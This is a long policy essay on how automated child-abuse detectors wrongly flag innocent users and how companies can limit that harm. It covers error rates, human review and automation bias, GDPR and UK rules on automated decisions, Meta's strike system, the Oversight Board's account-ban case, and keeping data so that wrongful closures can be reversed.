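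The problem is much worse with classifiers, because some people have many innocent pictures that resemble abuse. A parent may photograph a child's rash every day for a doctor, and a patient or nurse may store pictures of an intimate condition. An adult who looks young may share legal nude photos.

Suppose such an adult has 1,000 nude photos and the classifier has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one. It will flag about ten. A five-flag threshold, which almost never caught the user with random errors, would catch this person about 97% of the time. Requiring more flags protects people from random errors, but it does little for those whose ordinary photos the classifier tends to misjudge.

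A classifier with a low overall false-positive rate can still have a much higher rate for some kinds of photos. In the example of a billion photos, suppose that one million are lawful pictures of sick or undressed children and that the classifier flags 5% of them. These pictures would account for half of the 100,000 wrong flags, although they are only one photo in a thousand, and the overall false-positive rate would still be 0.01%.

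A company can find such a problem only by testing the groups separately. Apple did this for adult pornography and found no false matches in about 500,000 images. That is reassuring but doesn't prove much, because a test this small would find no errors about 5% of the time even if the true rate were six in a million, six times Apple's worst-case assumption.

Software that looks for grooming has a similar weakness. EU rules let it use risk factors such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child. Both factors are also present when an aunt, a tutor or a football coach writes to a teenager.

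### When one flag should be enough

How many innocent people a detector can acceptably flag depends on what the company does with a flag. If L is the harm an action does to an innocent user and H is the harm it prevents when the flag is right, then acting makes sense when precision, the share of flags that are right, is greater than L ÷ (L + H). Letting a trained reviewer open a file invades the user's privacy, but L is fairly small, so a fairly low precision can be enough. Closing an account permanently makes L much larger.

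H should include only the harm that the company prevents by acting before anyone checks the flag. If a reviewer can look at the flag the same day, that harm is usually much smaller than the whole harm of the abuse. Counting the whole harm where a child is in danger could make H so large that even a precision of 8% would seem to justify closing the account. Closing the account stops the user from sharing through it, but the report is what can lead the police to a child.

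One match with a verified list is good evidence of what a file is, and should be enough to block the file, freeze the account and have someone review it immediately. A threshold of thirty matches could miss cases like Google's, in which a single known file led police to three children. Extra matches may also add nothing. If the images of known victims in Mark Russo's dataset had been on the list, a single download would have put him over Apple's threshold four times over.

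One classifier flag on a new image should lead only to a review. Even after the second check in the example, more than a third of the remaining flags are wrong, which is too many to close accounts permanently without asking the user. Yubo now says that human experts must confirm suspected CSAM before its action is final.

Several flags should count for more than a single flag only if they are independent. If a different detector with the same error rates, but unrelated mistakes, also flagged the photo, precision would rise from 8% to more than 99%. A flag on another photo of the same infection would add almost no evidence, so a company should count flags from one event, such as photos taken in one evening or files downloaded together, as one flag.

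### The EU's rules for private messages

The EU's temporary exemption for scanning private messages lapsed on 3 April 2026 because its institutions could not agree on an extension. The Commission had proposed extending it by two years. The European Parliament wanted a shorter and narrower extension, and its talks with the Council, which represents the member states, failed. Parliament then rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026).

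Microsoft's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would continue their voluntary measures anyway. heise online's *Chat control* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that companies could no longer proactively look for abuse in private communication without a legal basis. A user flagged in those months may therefore have an objection to the scan itself, even if the flag was right.

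Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which restored the exemption, appeared in the EU's official journal on 28 July 2026, according to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026). The text, in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), sets several conditions that matter to a wrongly flagged user:

- A person must confirm new material or suspected grooming before the company reports it.
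- The company must limit errors "to the maximum extent possible" and correct their consequences without delay.
- When it blocks an account, it must tell the user how to complain to the company or a data protection authority, and that they can go to court.
- It must publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology every year, which the five companies did not do for 2023 and 2024.

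The regulation sets no maximum error rate, and "to the maximum extent possible" does not determine a threshold, since a company can always reduce false positives by missing more abuse. The duty to have a person confirm a flag applies to reports but does not expressly cover closing an account. The exemption concerns messaging and webmail, so these safeguards would not apply to a photo that a phone simply backs up to the cloud, as Mark's phone did.

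Negotiators have been working on permanent rules since the Commission proposed them in 2022. They have provisionally left out end-to-end encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. They still disagree about whether voluntary scanning may cover new material and grooming, and whether it should require specific targets and a judge's approval. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to the campaigner Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026). Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) reported that important points were still open on 2 December, six days before the planned end of the talks. If the final rules allow scanning only for known material, companies would have to stop using classifiers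 on private messages. That would remove the less precise method, but companies could not find new abuse images in those messages until someone had added the images to a list.

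## Human review before a penalty takes effect

The EU's restored exemption requires a person to confirm new material before a company reports it, but a person can confirm a flag in two seconds without thinking. In the example of a billion photos, precision after the second check was 64% or 13%, depending on how many wrong flags the reviewers rejected.

### What makes a review count

Data protection regulators have had to define what counts as a real review, because companies could otherwise avoid the rules on automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve". In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's Information Commissioner's Office expects a trained person to consider the relevant data before the decision takes effect and to have the authority to change it. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because nobody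 reviews the remaining decisions.

To judge a suspected abuse image, a reviewer needs the file and the software's reason for flagging it. The reviewer also needs to know how the file reached the account, since a photo from the user's own camera, a download of thousands of files and an upload by a hijacker call for different decisions. Messages and photos from the same hour may show why someone took a picture, and the account may show signs that a child or partner uses it too. Some context, such as a nurse's phone request for the photo, is not in the account.

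Reviewers also need the power to reject the system's decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example of a review without that power in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

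Reviewers with the formal power to override a system may still not use it. The EDPS notes that they may hesitate for fear of the consequences if the system later turns out to be right. That fear is probably strong in child-abuse cases, because a reviewer who wrongly rejects a flag may have left a child with an abuser, while one who wrongly confirms a flag will probably never hear about it. Quotas add to the pressure. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, writes that a typical outsourced moderator reviews hundreds of items a day and has to decide in seconds. Even a moderator who reviewed 400 items in eight hours without a break would have only 72 seconds for each, too little to read the messages around a photo.

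### How often people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people have to answer for the result. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people discount an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still does better than the human alternative. A reviewer of abuse flags could show either tendency, and so close an innocent user's account or dismiss real abuse.

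In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check supposedly AI-generated answers. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement about the company's greenhouse gas emissions, and marked the statements correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the statements and planted several kinds of error in them. Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules of the task.

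That pattern is bad for wrongly flagged users. An innocent medical photo is the harder kind of error because nothing in the picture looks out of place, so the reviewer has to know what the rule is for. If reviewers in the billion-photo example rejected 82% of the wrong flags, precision would be about 33%. If they rejected 31%, it would be about 11%, hardly better than without review.

Beck and colleagues had no group that checked the tables without an AI answer, so their experiment can't show whether people made mistakes because they deferred to the AI or because the task was hard. If a company's reviewers find the task too hard, they need training or a specialist, such as a pediatrician. If they defer to the classifier, the company should hide its score until they have decided.

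The experiment also tested some common remedies. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though it was only £0.75. People with a sceptical view of AI were more accurate than those who liked it. Participants who had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected an answer rejected fewer answers, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. But when a company closes accounts, wrongly penalising a user and wrongly clearing one aren't equally serious errors. If clearing a user takes a form and confirming a violation takes one click, more innocent people will lose their accounts.

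Experts make such mistakes too, even after forming their own opinion first. In an experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI about whether the percentage was above 25%. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but the risk when the AI is wrong must be higher, because the total includes assessments where it was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The numbers are small, and the comparison is only descriptive.

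Training may help reviewers reject wrong advice from software, but may not help them accept correct advice as much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task in which they could change their answers after receiving AI advice. The public switched to wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. The cadets' training and experience did not seem to make them similarly more willing to accept correct advice. A company that trained its reviewers only to resist the software might protect more innocent users without getting any better at recognising abuse.

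Reviewers who check cases one by one may also miss that a system treats some groups unfairly, because this kind of bias is hard to see in any single decision. Similarly, a reviewer who sees one photo at a time can't tell that the classifier flags pictures of sick children far too often. In a European Commission experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

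None of these experiments involved people who review abuse images. Those reviewers have more training and more at stake than online workers, but they also work faster and under more strain.

### Ben Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, thinks that a legal duty of human oversight can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms. His argument has three steps:

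1. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and the evidence suggests that they mostly cannot.
2. Because the law treats oversight as a safeguard, it lets agencies use faulty algorithms that they might otherwise have had to fix or abandon.
3. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's vendor can point to the person who approved the decision.

Green wrote about governments but extends his analysis beyond them. Google defended its decisions about the two fathers partly by pointing to its trained human reviewers, which fits the third step. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes his comments on Gmail account bans, in which he said that the overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

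The evidence that people defer too readily to automated systems is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with signs of this automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker in the three where experts did something close to their real work, and all four studies that found no bias also had experts doing familiar work. The difference may come from effort, since people paid per task have little reason to look carefully. These results suggest that human review may work better at companies that employ trained specialists than at those that outsource it to people with seconds for each decision.

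Green also accepts that the design of a review matters. People may do better if they reach their own decision before seeing the machine's answer. Companies could copy this only in part, because a reviewer whose queue contains only flagged files already knows the machine's answer. Mixing in unflagged private photos would hide it but would invade more people's privacy. A company could instead add test images, such as medical pictures whose owners have agreed to this use. The share of test images that reviewers wrongly confirm would also show how reliable the reviewers are.

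A third reply is that removing the reviewers would be worse, because even a poor reviewer rejects some of the wrong flags. But Green does not propose leaving the decisions to software. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm, show by evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval before it starts. The public has no such vote on Google's systems, but regulators could demand the evidence. A company that relies on human review would then have to publish how many planted errors its reviewers catch. The evidence requirement seems the most useful part of Green's proposal, because it lets each company measure the human ability that is in dispute.

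Lawmakers still rely on human oversight, the safeguard that Green criticises. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes "keep a human in the loop" as the default answer in current American proposals for government AI.

### Three legal standards

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. European regulators interpret the article as a ban that protects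 people even if they never invoke it. They also require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review".

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that lenders use. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply to a company that scores files for abuse on behalf of many platforms, if the platforms nearly always act on the score, though a court might not extend a ruling about credit that far. A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that reviewers are deferring to the software. Google's reviewers rejected very few hash matches, but careful reviewers would do the same if the list was good.

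The Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 to account closures in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some for persistently low ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022.

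In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reported that Uber said its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final decision.

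The authority objected to the temporary deactivations as well as the permanent ones, which is a warning for any company that freezes accounts automatically and reviews them afterwards. Unlike most people who lose their email for a day, the drivers lost income from the first day. But under the ICO's draft guidance, freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be a significant decision, so even a short freeze may count as one.

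The EU's Platform Work Directive gives stronger protection to people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It does not cover ordinary users, so a courier has a clearer right to a human decision than someone who loses a personal email account.

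The UK, by contrast, has loosened its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A company may now generally let software make a significant decision about a person if the company tells them and lets them respond, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health data.

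| Law | Who is protected | When a person must be involved |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone facing a decision with significant effects | Before the decision, unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, if the user asks |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms | Before the platform restricts, suspends or closes the account |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Anyone facing a decision with significant effects | Usually afterwards, if the user asks |

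The ICO's draft could also leave a gap for hash matching. Under the draft, a system does not make a decision when it automatically applies a simple rule set by a human, such as a shop's rule to reject certain payment cards. A company might argue that "block every file on the list" is such a rule. The argument is weaker if the system closes the whole account, because a match doesn't establish who uploaded the file.

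British companies do not yet have final guidance on these questions. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Clearer rules seem necessary, because the ICO (2026) has reported evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

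### What a review costs

The financial cost of review is fairly low for a company that scans a billion photos. In the example, reviewers would open 109,000 photos. At five minutes each, that would take about 9,100 hours, or roughly five people working full time for a year.

The harm to reviewers is harder to justify. They would see 9,000 images of abuse, and Blackwell notes that companies leave much of this work to poorly paid contractors in lower-wage countries, who are constantly exposed to objectionable material. A company can reduce the exposure by not asking people to confirm images that have already been identified. Low-resolution copies, which Apple planned to use, may also make the work less distressing, but they could hide the swelling or rash that explains a medical photo. AI models could do some of the viewing, though they bring other problems.

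The company can reduce the harm from delay by blocking the file from being shared while a reviewer looks at it. A slow review matters most when it holds up the report to the authorities, so reviewers should first check flags with signs of immediate danger.

Human review intrudes mainly on the privacy of innocent people. Many of the lawful photos that staff open would presumably show naked adults or children, since the classifier tends to flag such images. A fair review also needs context, and collecting it means looking through more of the user's data. A company can limit this by showing the reviewer only the flagged file and what surrounds it, such as the message it came with, and by requiring separate approval to search further. Asking the user for context is even less intrusive because the user decides what to reveal, but the company should save a copy of the evidence first.

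### How many reviewers each penalty needs

A second reviewer is worthwhile when the reduction in wrongful penalties outweighs the extra cost, as in the *Mathews* test. The table below uses the earlier assumptions that each reviewer confirms 98% of correct flags and rejects 95% of wrong ones. The company acts only if every reviewer confirms the flag. In the last row, the second reviewer knows the first reviewer's answer and goes along with 60% of the first one's mistakes.

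| Reviewers | Wrong flags left | Share of flags that are wrong | Unlawful photos wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 92% | 0 |
| One | 5,000 | 36% | 180 |
| Two, independent | 250 | 3% | 356 |
| Two, the second influenced by the first | 3,000 | 26% | 356 |

The second reviewer adds little work, because only the 13,820 photos that the first reviewer confirmed need another look, which is 13% of the first reviewer's load. The second reviewer should see the evidence without the first decision or the classifier's score, because most of the benefit disappears if they see the first reviewer's answer. When the two disagree, a specialist should decide, because dropping every disputed flag would clear 176 more photos that show real abuse.

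The number of reviewers should then rise with the harm that a mistake would do and with the difficulty of undoing it:

| Action | Reviewers before it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Blocking one file that matches a verified hash list | None |
| Freezing an account after such a match | None, if a person reviews the freeze the same day |
| Removing a file or freezing an account after a classifier's flag | One |
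| Reporting a new image or suspected grooming to the authorities | Two, or one if a child may be in immediate danger |
| Closing an account permanently or deleting its data | Two, independent of each other |

The automatic freeze is the most legally doubtful entry. In the EU, a freeze that shut the user out of something important would probably have to fall under one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. A safer version would block file sharing but leave email working until a reviewer had looked at the case.

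A ban for a single violation needs two reviewers, even when the flag comes from a hash match. The second reviewer should try to establish who put the image there by checking the logins, the account's other users and the source of the file, and doesn't need to see the image to do this. These checks could have helped Mark Russo.

Two reviewers will still make the same mistake if both lack the same fact, such as the nurse's request in Mark's case. When an innocent explanation would depend on facts outside the account, the company should also ask the user and wait for an answer before making the closure permanent.

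## Choosing a penalty that can be undone

Two independent reviewers can both miss a fact such as a nurse's request for a photo, so a company will penalise some innocent users however carefully it checks its flags. The harm from those mistakes depends largely on the penalty. Deleting an innocent user's account does more harm than stopping them from posting for a week, because they lose everything in the account.

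### The range of penalties

Companies can do much less than close an account, and some penalties are far easier to undo than others.

| Penalty | What it protects against | What the company can restore after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or blocking one item | The spread of that item | The item, and the user's record if the removal added a strike |
| Withdrawing a feature, such as livestreaming | Abuse that depends on the feature | The feature |
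| Blocking new posts, or making the account read-only | New posts and messages from the user | Everything except what the user would have posted meanwhile |
| Timed suspension | All use of the account until a set date | The account and its contents, but not missed messages or income |
| Freeze until a review ends | All use of the account, including by a hijacker, and the destruction of evidence | The account and its contents, though losses grow with the wait |
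| Permanent closure | The user's return to that account | The account, for as long as the company keeps the data |
| Closing every linked account | The same person's use of the company's other services | Each account separately, though perhaps not a phone number |
| Deleting the data | Later leaks or misuse of the data | Nothing |

Facebook increases its penalties as a user's strikes add up. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts* (2024), a first strike usually brings only a warning, and a user with two to six strikes may lose features, such as posting in groups, for a limited time. The seventh strike brings a one-day block on posting and commenting, the eighth three days, the ninth seven days and the tenth 30 days. If Meta finds that a post didn't break its rules, it restores the post and removes the strike and the restriction. Otherwise, the mistaken strike would make the user's next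 penalty heavier.

There is some evidence that mild penalties work. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues write in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* that strong evidence shows removing a post reduces repeat violations. They recommend time-outs and feature limits before a permanent ban, partly because users are more likely to read an explanation that comes with a penalty. According to Gizmodo, Meta said it relaxed its posting blocks in 2023 because explaining a removal prevented more repeat violations than quickly blocking the user. This evidence applies mainly to people who misunderstood a rule or were careless, since an explanation won't stop someone who trades abuse images.

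Even in child-abuse cases, a company could make an email account read-only instead of locking the user out completely. The user could then receive new messages and copy contacts, but not send, share or delete anything. The company would have to hide the stored files, because a guilty user could otherwise download abuse images the company had not yet found. It might also have to block messages from any child the user had been contacting. With a read-only account, Mark, one of the two fathers whom Google reported over medical photos, could still have received security codes by email. The police investigator tried to contact him at an email address that no longer worked, and might otherwise have reached him months earlier.

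### The account that threatened a journalist

On 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, published *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision on a permanently closed account. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Another called her a "whore" and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure.

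Meta did not review the threats promptly, and the journalist had to complain to Meta employees she knew. After her first complaint reached internal teams, Meta removed the sexual insult and gave the account a strike. After the second, it found the bullseye posts and closed the account and others linked to the same user, two of which had also posted about the journalist.

Meta can close an account permanently for too many strikes or for a single violation. This account was just short of the strike limit, so Meta relied on the threats. In the previous year, the account had broken rules on bullying, hateful conduct, sexual content and several other subjects, and Meta had restricted it ten times, including seven times for 30 days.

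The Board upheld the closure. It found that the bullseyes were credible threats to shoot the journalist and that the account, with so many followers, could incite others to attack her. It saw no sign that the threats were figurative and no public interest in keeping them online. The earlier strikes had not changed the user's behaviour, so the Board concluded that permanent closure was the least intrusive way to protect the journalist. She had told the Board that the user had a history of violence and was also stalking her offline.

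The closure was probably right, but the Board's argument from earlier penalties is weaker than it looks. All ten restrictions only stopped the user from livestreaming, while the threats were in ordinary posts, so the restrictions show little about how he would have responded to losing the ability to post for six months. The Board itself doubted that a livestreaming ban was an effective penalty for such posts. It also heard from the journalist but had no statement from the account holder, because Meta had referred the case and he had not appealed. The missing statement matters less for judging the threats, which anyone could see, than for judging the wider claim that he would not change.

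### Nothing between a livestreaming ban and closure

The Board mainly criticized the range of penalties available to Meta. For a violation that Meta considers a serious safety risk, its policy offered only permanent closure or waiting for strikes to build up. Instagram had even fewer options, because Meta counts strikes there but does not apply Facebook's temporary posting blocks. The only temporary penalty was a ban on livestreaming, which is open only to users with more than 1,000 followers. Many users never livestream, so the ban would not affect them.

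This is hard to reconcile with Meta's aim in *Account Integrity* of keeping penalties proportional to the violation, the account's history and the risk. The Board suggested putting an account into read-only mode for a set period, which would stop the behaviour that broke the rules. It also suggested a long suspension with an end date for cases with mitigating factors.

Meta already has such a suspension for public figures who incite or praise violence during civil unrest. It can stop them from posting for six or 12 months, or for two years in severe cases. Experts then assess whether the risk to the public has receded, and Meta extends the restriction if it has not. Public figures who return face heavier penalties for new violations. The same system could work for ordinary users, who can now lose their accounts permanently for a threat, with no scheduled review.

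The Board also found the rules unclear and in places contradictory. Meta's *Disabling accounts* (2025) says a user may face a 30-day posting block after five strikes. Meta's other page on restrictions gives the threshold as ten, and Gizmodo reported seven when Meta changed the system in 2023. Baig's AARP column *I've Been Banned From Facebook and Instagram Without Cause. Can I Appeal?*, which answers a banned reader, gives it as five.

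Users also can't easily tell an "egregious" violation, which can close an account at once, from a "severe" one, which counts as a heavier strike. The harasser's account stayed open despite a violation of Meta's policy on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity, the subject Meta uses as its example of closure after one occurrence. There may be a good explanation, since the policy covers nudity as well as exploitation, but an outsider couldn't work it out from the published rules.

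Many of the more than 750 public comments on the case that met the Board's terms came from people who said Meta had closed their accounts over child sexual exploitation when they had posted nothing of the kind. The comments are one-sided, and the number of actual mistakes is unknown. McConnell, a Board member, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that similar problems affect many, if not all, of the major platforms. The Board cannot yet hear such users' complaints itself. It advised companies on reasons and appeals, and asked them to publish the threshold for each penalty and to offer several levels of penalty before closure. Because the case was a pilot, this was guidance, not a formal recommendation to Meta.

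### A warning before suspension in the EU

EU law already treats a warning followed by a temporary suspension as the normal response to repeated abuse of a platform. Article 23 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to warn users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content" and then suspend them for "a reasonable period of time".

A parent with one wrongly flagged medical photo would not meet this description, because one photo isn't frequent and a picture whose lawfulness depends on why someone took it isn't manifestly illegal. The article would fit a user who keeps posting obvious abuse images after a warning, but few people would want a company to wait for a second image before acting.

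The article's protection is limited, however. It sets out when a platform must suspend someone, but does not expressly forbid closing an account sooner under the company's own rules. It does not define how long a reasonable period is. It covers platforms that spread users' content to the public, such as Instagram, but not private email, so the two fathers would have had no claim to a warning under it even if they had lived in the EU.

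### When permanence is worth the risk

The case for a permanent penalty depends on what it adds to a freeze. Let p be the chance that the user is innocent. Let B be the extra harm that permanence prevents if the user is guilty, and L the extra loss it causes if the user is innocent, both compared with keeping the account frozen. Permanence is justified only if

(1 − p) × B > p × L

which means that B must be greater than L × p ÷ (1 − p). The table applies this to the earlier example of a billion scanned photos.

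| Review before the penalty | p | B must be greater than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | About 11 times L |
| One reviewer | 0.36 | 0.56 of L |
| Two reviewers, the second influenced by the first | 0.26 | 0.35 of L |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.03 | 0.03 of L |

These values of p are somewhat too low, because they leave out innocent users whose accounts held illegal files, such as Mark Russo.

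With one reviewer, a company would have to show that making the penalty permanent prevents more than half as much harm (B) as it would cause an innocent person (L). That is difficult when the account is already frozen. The user can't share files or contact children through it, and the company can still report the user and give the evidence to the police, so permanence prevents almost no further harm. If B is only 1% of L, the company should not make the penalty permanent unless the chance that the user is innocent (p) is below about 1%. Even with two independent reviewers, p is about 3%.

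If nobody ever lifts a freeze, though, an innocent user loses as much as if the company had closed the account. L is therefore the whole loss multiplied by the chance that the company would later have restored the account. If that chance is 50%, then with one reviewer B would need to exceed 0.28 of the whole loss instead of 0.56. If the company never reconsiders, L is zero. A reversible penalty is valuable only if the company will look at new evidence, such as the police report that Google rejected in Mark's case.

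A company should also apply the test separately to closing an account and deleting its contents. Closing the account permanently may prevent some harm by stopping a guilty user from coming back, but deleting family photos and old emails protects almost nobody. If the worry is the illegal file, the company can remove that file from its ordinary systems, keep whatever the law requires as evidence, and leave the rest alone.

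### Repeat offenders who open new accounts

The best argument for permanent closure applies to people who return after every penalty, because a suspension that expires gives a harasser back the old account and its audience. In the Oversight Board's case, the man kept posting on platforms that Meta doesn't own, but to a much smaller audience. Losing 70,000 followers limited what he could do, so B was substantial. The threats were visible in the posts, so p was very low. Permanent closure easily passes the test if the only alternative is a short suspension.

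An indefinite freeze would have cut him off from the same followers, however. Closing an account also doesn't by itself stop a person from opening a new one. Meta closes accounts that people create to get around its restrictions, but a company can only do this if it recognises the person. That requires keeping some information about the old account, so deleting everything could make a repeat offender harder to catch.

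Rules against new accounts can also make a mistake worse. Someone Meta has wrongly banned will naturally try to sign up again, and several people told the Board that Meta had then closed their new accounts for evading the ban. If the company lifts the original ban, it should also cancel any penalty for evasion, since there would have been no ban to evade without the mistake.

Many strikes are stronger evidence of guilt than a single strike only if they are independent, and repeated flags from one classifier may not be. Before making a penalty permanent, the company should have someone review the strikes behind it, particularly those the user never appealed.

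The balance is different for accounts that a program has just created in bulk. Skeadas and colleagues point out that one person can write a script that creates hundreds of accounts a second, while human review is expensive. They would therefore require human review only for established accounts run by people. The test supports this, because the owner loses almost nothing when a minute-old account with no messages or contacts is closed. McConnell reports that Meta disables billions of accounts every year. Only about 4 billion people use its main services, so bulk-created accounts must be a large part of that total. The danger is that the same quick procedure may be used on an account that someone has had for 15 years.

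Meta also closes the accounts of people convicted of sexual offences against children or adults. A court has already tested the evidence, so the main risk is confusing two people with the same name. The company should check for that before it acts, but it has little reason to suspend a convicted abuser only temporarily from a service that many children use.

Meta may also restrict or close accounts because the user liked or saved forbidden posts, or belonged to a group that it later removed. This is much weaker evidence, because a person can join a group for an innocent reason or press a button by accident. Some commenters told the Board that Meta had banned them for interacting with posts it had allowed on its services. With p that high, the company should freeze the account or limit its features while it finds out what the user knew.

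### How long a closed account can still come back

A wrongful closure can be undone only while the data exists, and companies seldom say clearly when they will delete it. Google doesn't say how long after a failed appeal it deletes the data. Its general retention policy explains what happens when users delete their own data, not when Google closes their account. About 16 months after Google locked Mark out, he learned that it was deleting his account.

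Meta gives people 180 days to appeal against a closure, after which they can't get another review, according to Baig. He also quotes Meta as saying it "can't restore accounts that were disabled for severe violations". If Meta applied that rule to everyone it accuses, a wrongly accused user could never get their account back, so the rule makes sense only once a fair review has confirmed the violation. Meta has no fixed period for keeping users' data and decides "on a case-by-case basis" how long to keep it, under a privacy policy clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

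Other companies could keep closed accounts for months without much difficulty, since they already do so when people leave by choice. According to a comparison reported by Security Magazine, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Discord keep data for 180 days after users delete their accounts, WhatsApp, Reddit and Twitch for 90 days, and Snapchat for 60. These figures may not apply to banned accounts.

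Even 180 days would have been too short for Mark, because the police letter that cleared him arrived ten months after the closure. A better rule would require the company to keep the data until the appeals, any outside review and any police investigation had ended, and then to give the user a last warning before deleting it. To avoid keeping data forever because of police delays, the company could ask the police at fixed intervals whether the case was still open. The Google and Meta policies described here don't include such a rule.

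Keeping data is risky too, because stored messages can leak and the police can demand them, as they did with Mark's whole account. The company should lock the data so that its staff can open it only for a review, and delete it early if the user asks and it isn't needed for an investigation.

Users could protect themselves by downloading their data before a final deletion, but Google may refuse downloads in child-abuse cases, and Meta users report mixed experiences. The reader who wrote to Baig had to tap a "Download Your Information" button as part of a Meta appeal, and the appeal failed within minutes. Some commenters on the Board's case said they could not download anything. McConnell notes that people whose accounts are closed can lose all their photos and past messages, and that small businesses can lose their livelihood.

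### Linked accounts

One flag can close several accounts at once, and reversing the penalty means restoring all of them. PiunikaWeb (2026) collected reports from late March of people in at least five countries who had lost Facebook and Instagram together. One said that 13 years of memories were gone and that there was no appeal button. These reports come from the users themselves and don't show why Meta acted. In the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), a woman in the United States says that after copyright complaints she lost a Threads account and an Instagram account more than 15 years old.

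Acting on linked accounts is reasonable when one person uses all of them for the same abuse. Two of the harasser's other accounts had also targeted the journalist, so leaving them open would have let the harassment continue. But a shared email address or payment card shows only that accounts are connected. It may link a parent, a child and an ex-partner, as with the UK family that reported losing all its Google accounts.

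The company should therefore ask what closing each account would prevent. It can close an account that has itself been used for abuse, based on the evidence from that account. An account that might be misused next needs at most a limit on sharing while someone checks it. An account used for work, or to sign in to a bank, should stay open for reading unless there is a specific reason to close it.

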